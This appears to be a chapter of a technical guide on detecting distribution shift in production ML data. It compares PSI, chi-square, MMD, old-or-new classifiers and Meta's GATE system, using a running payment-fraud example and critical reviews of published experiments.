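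Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with network traffic in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*. Above about 1,000 rows, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test often flagged more inputs as changed than Wasserstein distance did, so they used the test for smaller samples and a normalised Wasserstein distance for larger ones.

A fixed limit on PSI can raise false alarms when samples are small. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten categories, and PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them although nothing had changed. They also simulated samples of 500 with a real change whose true PSI was 0.1, and PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of them. A limit of 0.25 should not catch a change of 0.1, so the second result is a failure to detect the change, as they treat it, only if a change of that size matters for the model.

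Potgieter and colleagues also compared the methods on data from a large South African financial company. In six comparisons with 10,000 borrowers each, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was significant every time, while PSI was below 0.10 in five. Potgieter and colleagues don't report whether the company's models had become less accurate, so these results can't show which method was more useful.

### Combining size and evidence

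One solution is to test whether a change exceeds a stated tolerance instead of whether there is any change. Potgieter and colleagues do this with a chi-square statistic. Suppose the fraud team tolerates a change of 1 point in each currency group's share and treats the reference shares as exact. If all four shares moved by 1 point, the statistic for 100,000 payments would average about 323 and exceed 380 only 5% of the time. The team therefore sets its limit at 380 instead of 7.81. Moving half a point from euros to the other currencies gives about 55, which would be highly significant in an ordinary test but falls below the new limit. The five-point change gives 5,500 and raises an alarm.

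The limit is lenient for common currencies because it allows for the worst case in every category at once. Moving 2 points from euros to dollars, twice the tolerance, gives only about 213, which passes. Potgieter and colleagues also recommend setting the tolerance in proportion to the random variation in the shares, which shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, their tolerance is only 0.15 points. A company with a lot of data would probably do better to base the tolerance on how much change its model can withstand.

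*Harbormaster* uses a simpler rule, which counts an input as drifted if its PSI is at least 0.25, or if its PSI is at least 0.1 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value below 5%. The first condition has no significance test, and with ten categories and 100 rows in each sample, PSI reaches 0.25 by chance almost one time in five. With 100,000 payments, the p-value requirement in the second condition has almost no effect, because a PSI of at least 0.1 nearly always comes with a tiny p-value.

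The payment company may only need to measure the largest change in any share. With 100,000 payments, chance moves the euro's share by only about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to exceed a limit of 1 point. The team would still need to know how much the share normally varies from day to day, since customers' habits differ between Sundays and Mondays.

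### Finding the categories that moved

The team can't tell from a high PSI or chi-square value which category to investigate. Ba therefore calculates how much each category contributes to the G-statistic, a close relative of the chi-square statistic. In the currency example, the other currencies contribute 87% and euros 13%. Ba suggests flagging any category that contributes more than 2/*r* of the total, which is twice an equal share. With four categories the threshold is 50%, so only the other currencies are flagged. Comparing changes in share wouldn't distinguish the two, because euros lost as many percentage points as the other currencies gained.

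In one of Ba's examples, a banking chatbot received 5,000 requests in each of two weeks, and questions about account balances rose from 25% to 33% of requests. The PSI was 0.036, but the calibrated statistic was about 90, far above the limit of 9.49 for five categories. Balance questions contributed 61% of the total and were the only category above the 40% threshold. Ba calls the customary PSI limits misleading here because they would trigger no action. But Ba also describes the change as small and not an emergency, which is close to the customary label for such a PSI, "little change."

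Ba takes a positive contribution to mean that a category has grown and a negative one to mean that it has shrunk. This doesn't work when the team compares two samples, because the contributions can't be negative. Euros and the other currencies both have positive contributions, although one share fell and the other rose, so the team has to look at the shares to find the direction of each change.

Identifying which categories changed takes more data than detecting a change. In simulations where two of five categories had changed, Ba's method identified exactly those two in 61% of trials with 500 rows in each sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000.

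## Detecting change across many inputs, images and text

A measure that compares one input at a time can't detect a change in how two inputs are related. Suppose customers with older accounts tend to make larger payments, and the mix-up that gave customers each other's account ages in the training data now happens in production. The table splits payments at the median amount and median account age.

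| Kind of payment | Reference share | Today's share |
|---|---|---|
| Large, older account | 35% | 25% |
| Small, older account | 15% | 25% |
| Large, newer account | 15% | 25% |
| Small, newer account | 35% | 25% |

Half of today's payments are still large, and half still come from older accounts. The data still contains the same amounts and account ages, so PSI, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and Wasserstein distance detect no change in either input. In their survey of detection methods, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) write that people can hardly notice such a change in correlation without a machine's help.

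The fraud model has four inputs, which form six pairs, so the team could tabulate them all. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which form 4.7 million pairs. A change may also involve three or more numbers at once. Engineers therefore use methods that compare whole records.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The first method measures how similar records are to each other. A function called a kernel gives each pair of payments a similarity between 0 and 1. A common choice is

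κ(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/σ),

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the two payments and σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The team should first put the inputs on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. Otherwise a difference of 500 euros would count for far more than a difference of five payments an hour.

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages:

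MMD² = (average similarity of two reference payments) + (average similarity of two production payments) − 2 × (average similarity of one of each)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and the result is close to zero. The name comes from an equivalent definition. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any one function from a certain set of smooth functions.

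For the mixed-up ages, suppose two payments have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind in the table, 0.5 if they differ in either amount or age, and 0.25 if they differ in both. The average similarity is then 0.5725 between two reference payments, 0.5625 between two payments with mixed-up ages, and 0.5625 between one of each. MMD² is therefore 0.5725 + 0.5625 − 2 × 0.5625, or 0.01.

To find out whether 0.01 could be due to chance, the team can use a permutation test. They pool the two sets, split the payments at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and calculate MMD² again. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share that gave at least 0.01. With 500 payments in each set, fewer than 1 shuffle in 1,000 would reach 0.01, but with only 50 in each, about 1 in 5 would, and the team couldn't conclude that the data had changed.

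The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of payments. Comparing two sets of 100,000 means calculating about 20 billion similarities, so teams usually test a sample or use one of the faster approximations that Gretton and colleagues mention.

### A classifier that tells old data from new

The second method trains a new classifier to predict whether a payment comes from the reference data or from production. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the steps. The team takes, say, 10,000 payments from each source, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them, trains the classifier on half of them and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the accuracy will be about 50%, no better than chance, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* test payments, which is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000.

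For the mixed-up ages, the best strategy is to guess "reference" for large payments from older accounts and small payments from newer ones, and "production" for the rest. This is right for 70% of reference payments and 50% of production payments, so the accuracy is 60%, which is 20 standard deviations above chance. With only 100 test payments, the same accuracy would be only two standard deviations above chance.

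The classifier has to be able to find this strategy. A logistic regression that adds up a separate contribution from each input would stay at 50%, because neither input is informative by itself. Decision trees can struggle too, since they split the data on one input at a time. In the 2024 journal version of their survey, *One or two things we know about concept drift*, Hinder and his co-authors tested several detectors on artificial data, including some where the correlation between two inputs changed sign. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests run on each input separately did little better than chance. A classifier made of decision trees had similar trouble, but the kernel methods did not.

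*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two other disadvantages of testing a classifier's accuracy. The payments used for training can't be reused in the test, which is a problem for small datasets. The test is also less sensitive because it only counts right and wrong guesses and ignores how confident each guess was.

The classifier also helps explain the change, because the team can look at the payments it most confidently assigns to production and the inputs it relies on most. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, tried this kind of classifier with a model that predicts whether New York taxi passengers will tip more than 20%. They trained the model on rides from January 2020 and followed it from February. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the inputs they plotted gave significant results throughout, even while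 the model worked well. In late March, just as the model's accuracy began to fall, the classifier became clearly better at telling old rides from new ones. This is one case, and the pandemic was an unusually large change, but it suggests that a classifier's performance can be a more useful measure than a p-value when there is a lot of data.

### Reducing an image to a few numbers

The third method reduces each record to fewer numbers before testing it. This matters most for images, because irrelevant numbers make a change harder to find. Hinder and his co-authors found in their experiments that every detector got much worse as they added inputs that hadn't changed.

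One way to shrink an image is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes earlier work that applied MMD to such lists from chest X-rays to detect changes, including the appearance of COVID-19.

Another way is to use the deployed model itself, as Lipton and colleagues proposed for detecting label shift. A model that recognises ten kinds of object gives each image ten probabilities. The team runs it on production images and on reference images that were not used in training, then applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the ten probabilities. Because each test could raise a false alarm, the team divides its 5% significance level by ten (the Bonferroni correction) and raises an alarm only if the smallest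 p-value is below 0.5%. The fraud model outputs only a score, so one test is enough. If the model has learned that large payments from new accounts are risky, the mixed-up ages will probably change the distribution of scores.

Any reduction of the data to a few numbers can hide a change, because many different images produce the same numbers. If the fraud model ignored the combination of amount and age, a change in that combination might not affect its scores at all.

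### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods, and later work followed their approach. They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They simulated ten shifts by adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, removing images of one class, making tiny changes designed to fool the model, and combining some of these. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 images and repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data.

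The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected at the 5% significance level.

| What the researchers tested | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder's numbers | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
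| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Model's predicted class only | Chi-square | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old-or-new classifier | Accuracy compared with 50% | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's output probabilities worked best overall, even for shifts that were not label shifts. They are also convenient because a company already computes them for every input. Reducing them to the predicted class loses a lot of information, since an image of a 6 whose probability has fallen from 99% to 60% is still classified as a 6. The old-or-new classifier needed more data than the other methods, probably because it has to train on half of the images before it can test anything.

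These averages combine easy and hard cases. When every image was a zero and some were also rotated or moved, tests on the output probabilities always detected the shift with 20 images. The same tests detected the faintest noise 10% of the time with 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 84% when a shift affected all of them and 54% when it affected a tenth.

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. But they did not design any of their shifts to change only the correlations between numbers while preserving each number's distribution. So their result doesn't show that separate tests would detect the mixed-up ages, and later experiments by Hinder and his co-authors suggest they wouldn't.

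### Labelling the most typical new examples

The old-or-new classifier was slow to detect shifts but useful for examining them. Rabanser and colleagues took the images it most confidently classified as new, obtained their correct labels, and measured the deployed model's accuracy on them. Low accuracy suggests that the shift is harmful. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

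In one experiment, the reference images showed objects from angles up to 175 degrees, and the new images showed the same objects from the other side. The tests detected the shift, but the model recognised the objects just as well. The tests also found a difference, again harmless, between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. Many of the most typical test images were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred.

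The payment company could do the same by phoning the customers behind the 100 payments that look most like production and least like the reference data. Within days, without waiting for chargebacks, it would have a result indicating whether the model handles the new kind of payment. But these payments are the most changed ones, so the model's error rate on them may be much higher than on the whole batch. The company would need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

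### Later tests, including one on 137.5 million rows

Researchers still use the methods from *Failing Loudly* as baselines. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on general-purpose models for tables, both compare their detectors with tests on model outputs and with classifiers trained to tell old data from new.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the original study. Its detection rates for three methods differed from the original rates by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. It did not repeat the test on output probabilities, so it doesn't confirm the original study's most useful finding. It also reported results separately for the two image collections, which the original had averaged together. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined shift on MNIST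 but only about 60% of those on CIFAR-10.

The researchers then tested a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online shopping company. Each row describes a collection of products for the site's recommendation system. The table had no usable record of outcomes, so they invented a yes-or-no label. At first the label was "yes" if a collection had any visual similarity to the item it started from. Later in the data, they switched some rows to a rule based on textual similarity. They divided the data into 50 batches and compared each with a fixed reference sample, testing ten columns and the label together.

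An exact MMD would have taken too long on batches of 2.75 million rows, so the researchers converted each row into 200 numbers using cosine waves with random directions (random Fourier features), averaged these numbers over each batch and compared the averages. This approximates MMD in time proportional to the number of rows, and it took 2.7 seconds per batch. They also tried the sliced Wasserstein distance, which combines the columns of each row into a single number using random weights, computes the Wasserstein distance between the resulting sets of numbers, and averages this distance over many random choices of weights.

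| Method | Changed batches detected, strong drift | Unchanged batches flagged, strong drift | Changed batches detected, weak drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate MMD | 80% | 3% | 0% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 83% | 10% | 10–17% |
| Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strong drift changed 5% to 10% of all labels, and weak drift changed 0.3% to 0.6%. The separate tests detected everything only because they raised an alarm for every batch. Two of the columns were identification numbers, one with 5.9 million distinct values. The researchers had taken the first rows of each dataset instead of random ones, so these columns always looked different. A team can avoid this by sampling both datasets the same way and leaving identifiers out of the test.

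In each run, the approximate MMD flagged one batch that had no artificial drift, apparently the same one every time. The researchers found that this batch's collections were 19% larger than average and 11% to 13% less similar to their starting items. Because its data really was different, the alert was not entirely a false alarm.

Pullu and colleagues point out that the results come from one table and one run of each scenario. The 95% detection rate for sudden drift, for example, is 20 of 21 batches, with a confidence interval from 77% to 99%. They set the alarm threshold using 29 unchanged batches that also count towards the reported false alarm rate.

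The study is good evidence that an approximate MMD can run on very large tables, but weaker evidence that it finds changes that single-column checks miss. The new rule gave more "yes" labels than the old one. At full strength, the strong drift raised their share from about 22% to 32%, which a simple check on the label column would also detect. Pullu and colleagues accept that this shift may explain some of the success, and say that separating its effect from that of the joint change would require further tests.

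### A changed batch and an unusual input

All these tests check whether a batch has changed, which is different from checking whether one input is unusual. After the advertising campaign, 40% of payments came from new accounts, but each of those payments was of a familiar kind. Conversely, if someone sends a photograph of a cat to a model that reads chest X-rays, that day's batch barely changes, but the model's answer for that image is meaningless.

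Out-of-distribution scoring gives each input a number for how unfamiliar it is, so that software can send the most unfamiliar ones to a person. The simplest score is the model's highest class probability, which should be lower for unfamiliar inputs. It needs no extra training, but models can be confidently wrong. Another score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, allowing for how the values usually vary together. If large payments usually come from old accounts, a large payment from a new account would score higher than an equally large one from an old account. For images, engineers usually calculate this distance from the numbers inside the network instead of the pixels.

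Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested such scores on aerial photographs. They trained models to recognise scenes such as coasts in one collection, then gave them photographs of the same kinds of scene from other collections. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these. Six scores for single images had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen new image gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Thresholds that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 83% to 88% of the other, so they would be of little use for deciding when a drone should ask for help.

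Tests on groups of 16 to 64 images generally worked better, and most improved as the groups grew. The Cramér-von Mises test had high detection rates even with 16 images. A rough calculation shows why groups help. If the scores are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.77 means the new images' average score is about one standard deviation from the familiar images' average. The scores overlap too much to classify single images reliably, but the average of 16 scores varies only a quarter as much as a single score, so the same difference becomes about four standard deviations. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* includes a detector of this type, which applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a batch of single-input scores.

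Collecting a group of images takes time, which matters for a fast-moving drone. The quickest single-image score took 0.15 milliseconds to compute. Almansour and Tonguz also note that their collections differ in several ways at once, so the results don't show which kinds of change are hard to detect. A photograph of something entirely new to the model would probably be easier to detect than a photograph of another coast.

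### Prompts and documents

Text has no fixed set of columns, so a team has to decide what to measure. If the payment company uses a language model to answer customers' messages, the team could start by measuring these properties.

| Property | How to compare it | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | Quantiles or Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Customers start pasting whole invoices into their messages |
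| Language | Largest change in any share | Polish messages appear after the company opens in Poland |
| Topic | Largest change in any share, or PSI | Questions about refunds double |
| Embedding | MMD or an old-or-new classifier | Customers ask about the same topics in a different way |

The first three reduce each message to one number or category, so the methods for single inputs apply. Tracking topics requires a program that sorts messages into a fixed list of topics. The team should watch the share of messages that fit none of them, because messages on new subjects will end up there. The company should also measure the customer's words separately from the instructions its software adds to each prompt. If a developer makes those instructions 40 words longer, every prompt gets longer even though customers are writing as they did before.

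An embedding is a list of often several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings can reveal changes that no existing category covers. In an early demonstration on text, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers on different subjects. With 216 test examples, their classifier always distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning, while the full version of MMD did so in 91% of trials. When both groups came from the Bayesian papers, the classifier gave a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

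The result of a comparison also depends on the model that computes the embeddings. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, reports MMD between datasets under two embedding models, one of them adapted to the task. The table shows the MMD values for the question embeddings, multiplied by 10,000.

| Questions compared with the training data | Adapted model | Original model |
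|---|---|---|
| Same source | 20.02 | 20.16 |
| Reworded questions | 20.10 | 20.22 |
| TextVQA, a different dataset | 21.92 | 21.98 |
| VizWiz, a different dataset | 23.18 | 23.32 |

Both models rank these datasets in the same order, but the original model gives a higher value to unchanged questions than the adapted model gives to reworded ones. A limit chosen for one model would therefore be wrong for the other. The values near 20 are also probably not evidence of any shift. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset, so if the calculation includes the similarity of each example to itself, which is always 1, this adds 1/1,000 + 1/1,000, or 20 on the table's scale. Leaving out these self-comparisons, as Rabanser and colleagues do, makes the expected value for unchanged data zero.

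Changing the embedding model between the reference data and production causes a much larger error. The numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning, so two models can produce the same similarities between messages but place those messages in different positions. One model might represent a refund request as (1, 0) and a question about fees as (0, 1), while the new model does the reverse. If the company compares last month's stored embeddings with today's, MMD will be large and a classifier may tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, even if customers are sending the same messages.

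To check for this, the team can run 1,000 old messages through both models and compare the embeddings. The messages are identical, so any difference must come from the models. The team can solve this by storing the original text, recording which version of the model produced each embedding, and recomputing the reference embeddings whenever the version changes. If privacy rules prevent the company from keeping customers' messages, it can run both models side by side for a few weeks before the switch and build a new reference set from the new model's embeddings.

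## Learning normal variation from past batches

Every test for a change in production data compares that data with a baseline. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, makes choosing the baseline a separate step and lists the training data, a reference dataset and a validated period among the options. None of these works well alone for payments, because Saturday's payments differ from Tuesday's even when nothing is wrong.

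Suppose the fraud team monitors the share of payments with an hourly count above zero. This share averages 10% but rises at weekends, when more people visit several shops in an hour. The last column shows what the company would record if half the lookups of recent payments failed.

| Day | Normal share | Share if half the lookups fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Tuesday | 8.8% | 4.4% |
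| Wednesday | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Thursday | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Friday | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Saturday | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Sunday | 11.7% | 5.9% |

If the team compares each day with last month's average and allows a difference of 1 percentage point, it gets alarms on four normal days a week. Comparing each day with the day before gives false alarms every Saturday and Monday, and also makes a lasting fault look normal within a day. If the lookups start failing on a Tuesday, the share drops from 9.0% to 4.4%, but on Wednesday it is 4.5%, which looks like a slight improvement.

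Holidays cause larger differences. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of New Year's Eve, when a larger share of New York's taxi rides take place near Times Square, but the kind of ride that earns a high tip stays the same.

### A rolling seven-day range

One solution is a range that moves with the data. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a longer account of their work at Meta, give this formula for a daily statistic:

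normal range = (average of the previous seven days) ± *z* × (standard deviation of the previous seven days)

The shares in the table have an average of 10.0% and a standard deviation of 1.42 points. With *z* = 3, the range runs from 5.7% to 14.3%, and every normal day falls inside it. If half the lookups fail on a Monday, the share is 4.5%, which is below the range, and the team gets an alarm. If the same fault happens on a Saturday, the share is 6.3% and the team gets no alarm, because the ordinary difference between weekdays and weekends widens the range enough to include it.

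Including a faulty day in the calculation widens the range further. Once Monday's 4.5% is among the previous seven days, the average drops to 9.4% and the standard deviation rises to 2.4 points. Tuesday's range is therefore 2.1% to 16.6%, so its share of 4.4% passes even though half the lookups are still failing. To prevent this, the team has to exclude days with known faults.

A slow fault may never cause an alarm. Suppose the other team changes the identifiers gradually, so that another 1% of lookups fail each day. The recorded share then falls by about 0.1 points a day. The average covers the previous seven days, which have a mean age of four days, so the range lags only about 0.4 points behind the data. After 50 days, half the lookups fail, and every day's data has passed the check.

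The team can catch this by also comparing each week's average with a fixed value, the 10% from a month when the model worked well. If it allows a difference of 1 percentage point, it gets an alarm after about two weeks. Seasons and lasting changes in how customers shop will also trigger this second check, so some of its alarms will be harmless.

### Comparing similar days

The team could instead compare each Saturday only with earlier Saturdays. If the last four had shares of 12.3%, 12.5%, 12.7% and 12.9%, the same formula gives a range of 11.9% to 13.3%, which would catch the fault even if only 6% of the lookups failed. But four values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the shares follow a bell curve, about one normal Saturday in ten will fall outside such a range. Using eight Saturdays reduces this to about one in thirty, but the oldest is then two months old and may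 be from a different season.

*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system that handles trends and cycles by differencing, which means looking at changes instead of levels. If a website's daily traffic grows from 100,000 to 152,000 rows, no fixed range fits it, but the daily increase stays at around 1,000 to 3,000. For a weekly cycle, the system can subtract the value from seven days earlier. But with differencing, a drop caused by a fault on one Saturday makes the next Saturday look like a sudden rise, and a fault that develops slowly looks like an ordinary trend.

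A forecast can combine the trend, the weekday and the season. *Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning* describes experiments in which researchers at Amazon recorded each column's statistics over time, forecast the next values and compared the new batch with the forecast. Black Friday happens only once a year, so there is still little past data for forecasting it, and the team probably has to use wide limits that day and ask someone to look at the results.

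Some variation comes from changes in the mix of payments. Suppose 19% of mobile payments and 5% of other payments come from new accounts, and mobile payments make up 30% of the total on weekdays and 50% at weekends. The overall share from new accounts is then 9.2% on weekdays and 12% at weekends. If a bug raises the mobile figure to 28% on a weekday, the overall share is 11.9%, which would be normal for a Sunday. The team would notice the change immediately if it looked at mobile payments separately. A method that Bylois and co-authors published in 2024 searches past batches for stable subgroup statistics and turns them into tests. In experiments with two datasets and seven kinds of artificial error, it did significantly better than statistics for whole batches.

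Dividing the data too finely also causes problems, because each group has too few rows. A currency with 1% of the payments has 1,000 a day but only about 40 an hour. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulates 30 days of monitoring, reports that PSI raises frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 rows.

### The alerts that Meta's engineers silenced

Meta has models with tens of thousands of inputs, and it retrains many of them every few hours or days. With so many inputs, bugs almost always corrupt some of them, but often the corrupted inputs matter too little to affect predictions. Shankar and colleagues wanted to detect when a day's data was bad enough to keep a newly trained model out of use. They needed to catch broken models without blocking new ones so often that Meta was left with an outdated one.

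An earlier system had encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of an input's values that are not missing. The alerts notified the engineer on duty if any input's completeness dropped by more than 30%. So many were false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some improved the results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

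Alerting on every 30% drop can produce many false alarms when a team monitors many inputs. If each of 20,000 inputs has such a drop for a harmless reason once in ten years, the team gets about five false alarms a day.

### How GATE compares days

Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE, which works in five steps:

1. It computes six statistics for each input every day: completeness, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day.
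2. It groups inputs whose statistics tend to rise and fall together. For example, a model might have separate inputs for whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds. This step uses only the daily statistics, because grouping petabytes of raw data would take too long.
3. It converts each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between today's value and the average of the previous seven days, and ignores whether the difference is positive or negative.
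4. It averages the z-scores within each group. With 100 groups and six statistics, each day becomes a list of 600 numbers.
5. It measures the distance between today's list and those of the most similar past days. If the average distance is unusually large, it raises an alarm.

A Saturday therefore doesn't have to resemble an average day, as long as it resembles some earlier days, which will often be Saturdays too.

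According to the text, the last step uses only past days without corrupted data. The printed formula does the opposite, multiplying the distance by 1 for corrupted days and by infinity for all others, so only corrupted days could count as similar. The two cases are probably reversed by mistake, since only the version in the text makes sense.

Using GATE therefore requires knowing which past days were corrupted. In the study, a day counts as corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse the next day, which Meta can measure because it soon learns what people clicked on. The payment company would have to wait months for chargebacks. Until then, it could only leave out days with faults it had found in other ways.

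Grouping reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a fault. Suppose a group has 50 inputs, one with a z-score of 15 and the rest with ordinary scores of 0.8. The group's average is 1.1, which hardly stands out. This matters because, according to Shankar and colleagues, an engineering bug typically breaks a single input.

Ignoring the direction of a change can also hide faults. On a normal Saturday, the share of payments with an hourly count above zero is 1.8 standard deviations above the weekly average. If 18% of lookups fail on a Monday, the share is 1.8 standard deviations below the average. GATE treats these two deviations as the same, so it would have to detect the fault from the other five statistics.

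### The test on two Instagram pipelines

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines that predict whether users will click on recommended photos or videos. Each had at least 20,000 inputs. One pipeline's data covered June 5 to July 5, 2022, and the other's covered July 15 to August 15.

A day counted as a failure if the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) rose above its seven-day average, its calibration error (the mismatch between predicted and actual click rates) was too large, or the number of clicks fell below its seven-day average. The researchers used three sets of limits, from mild to severe.

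| Rise in loss | Calibration error | Fall in clicks | Failures, first pipeline | Failures, second pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 33% of days (about 10) | 59% (about 19) |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 23% (about 7) | 47% (about 15) |
| 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% (about 5) | 44% (about 14) |

The baseline was a method from 2021 by Redyuk and others. Redyuk, Markl and Schelter had argued in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Unsupervised Data Quality Validation on Dynamic Data* (2020), for checks that need neither hand-written rules nor labelled examples, because experts' knowledge is often incomplete and data changes. The 2021 method computes seven statistics for every input, joins them into one long list per day without grouping the inputs, and compares the list with its nearest neighbours among past days.

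The researchers mainly measured precision at 90% recall, which is the share of alarms that were correct when each method's alarm limit was set to catch 90% of the failures. GATE had the highest precision in every case, though a test based on Wasserstein distance sometimes matched it. On average over the three sets of limits, GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second. When the researchers averaged precision over all possible alarm limits, the baseline did best on the second pipeline, and GATE reached 90% of the baseline's score.

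These ratios are based on very few days. With five failures, a method has to catch all five to reach 90% recall, because four would be only 80%. Its precision then depends on the failure that looks most like a normal day. Precision is 50% if catching that failure means accepting five false alarms, and 33% if it means accepting ten. In the second pipeline, an alarm that went off every day would have had 44% to 59% precision, so no method could have much more than doubled that.

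The researchers also chose the alarm limits knowing which days had failed, but an engineer has to choose them in advance. Both months were in summer, so they didn't include Black Friday or Christmas. The test is reasonable evidence that GATE suited these two pipelines better than the baseline, but the 2.9 figure could easily be very different in another month.

The baseline's rescaling may also have hurt its performance. As Shankar and colleagues describe it, the baseline rescales each day's list of statistics to run from 0 to 1. In their example, one input has a mean of 1,993 on both days, while another input's mean falls from 284,448 to 300. The unchanged 1,993 becomes about 0.007 on the first day and 1 on the second, when it is the largest number in the list. Rescaling each statistic across days would avoid this, so part of GATE's advantage may come from better rescaling rather than from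 grouping.

### Why the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did badly

Shankar and colleagues also tried Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each input and got many false alarms. They explain that the test measures only the largest gap between two distributions, so it can give a large result when just 1% of the rows are outliers, even if they barely affect the model.

That isn't true of the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares shares of rows and so can't exceed 1 percentage point when 1% of them change. The researchers instead describe recording the values at the 1st to 99th percentiles of each input and taking the largest difference between today's percentiles and the average of the previous week's.

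The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose a bug records 1.5% of payments as a million euros each. The ordinary distance is at most 1.5 percentage points, but the 99th percentile jumps from 1,000 euros to a million, so the researchers' version gives a difference of 999,000 euros. Their explanation therefore fits the statistic they describe but not the standard test.

It also doesn't fully explain why their Wasserstein version did better. That version adds up the differences at all 99 percentiles, so it includes the same 999,000 euros. The standard test would probably have raised too many alarms as well, but for a different reason. Tiny changes become statistically significant in very large datasets.

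### Finding an audio bug

GATE's groups also helped engineers diagnose a sharp drop in one model's performance that had gone unexplained for several days. The model had more than 10,000 inputs, and most of them had at least one unusual statistic, so a list of unusual inputs was no help. Many inputs in the group that GATE ranked as most unusual concerned audio and had unusual Wasserstein distances, which led the engineers to a bug in the sound.

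This is a single case, and the engineers already knew the model was doing badly. But it shows an advantage of grouping over methods that compress the inputs into a few abstract numbers, because an engineer can read the names of the inputs in a group.

According to GATE's *How it Works*, a later, free version of the software no longer uses the Wasserstein distance. Its developers found the distance slow to compute and less useful than other statistics, although it stood out in the audio case. This version groups inputs only if there are more than ten, so it wouldn't group the fraud model's four. It raises an alarm when a day's distance is in the top 10% of distances, which means about three alarms a month even if nothing changes.

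The method also needs past batches to learn from. At Meta, it took at least a week to start producing meaningful alarms, and Shankar and colleagues suggest using simpler checks until then. They also say a simple completeness check could be an option for models with few inputs.

### Choosing checks automatically

Tu and colleagues' system at Microsoft chooses both the statistics to check and their limits. It damages copies of a column in 60 ways, for example by deleting values or changing units, and selects the checks that catch the most damage with the fewest expected false alarms. If a table has always had one row for each of the 50 American states, the system might require the state column to have exactly 50 different values.

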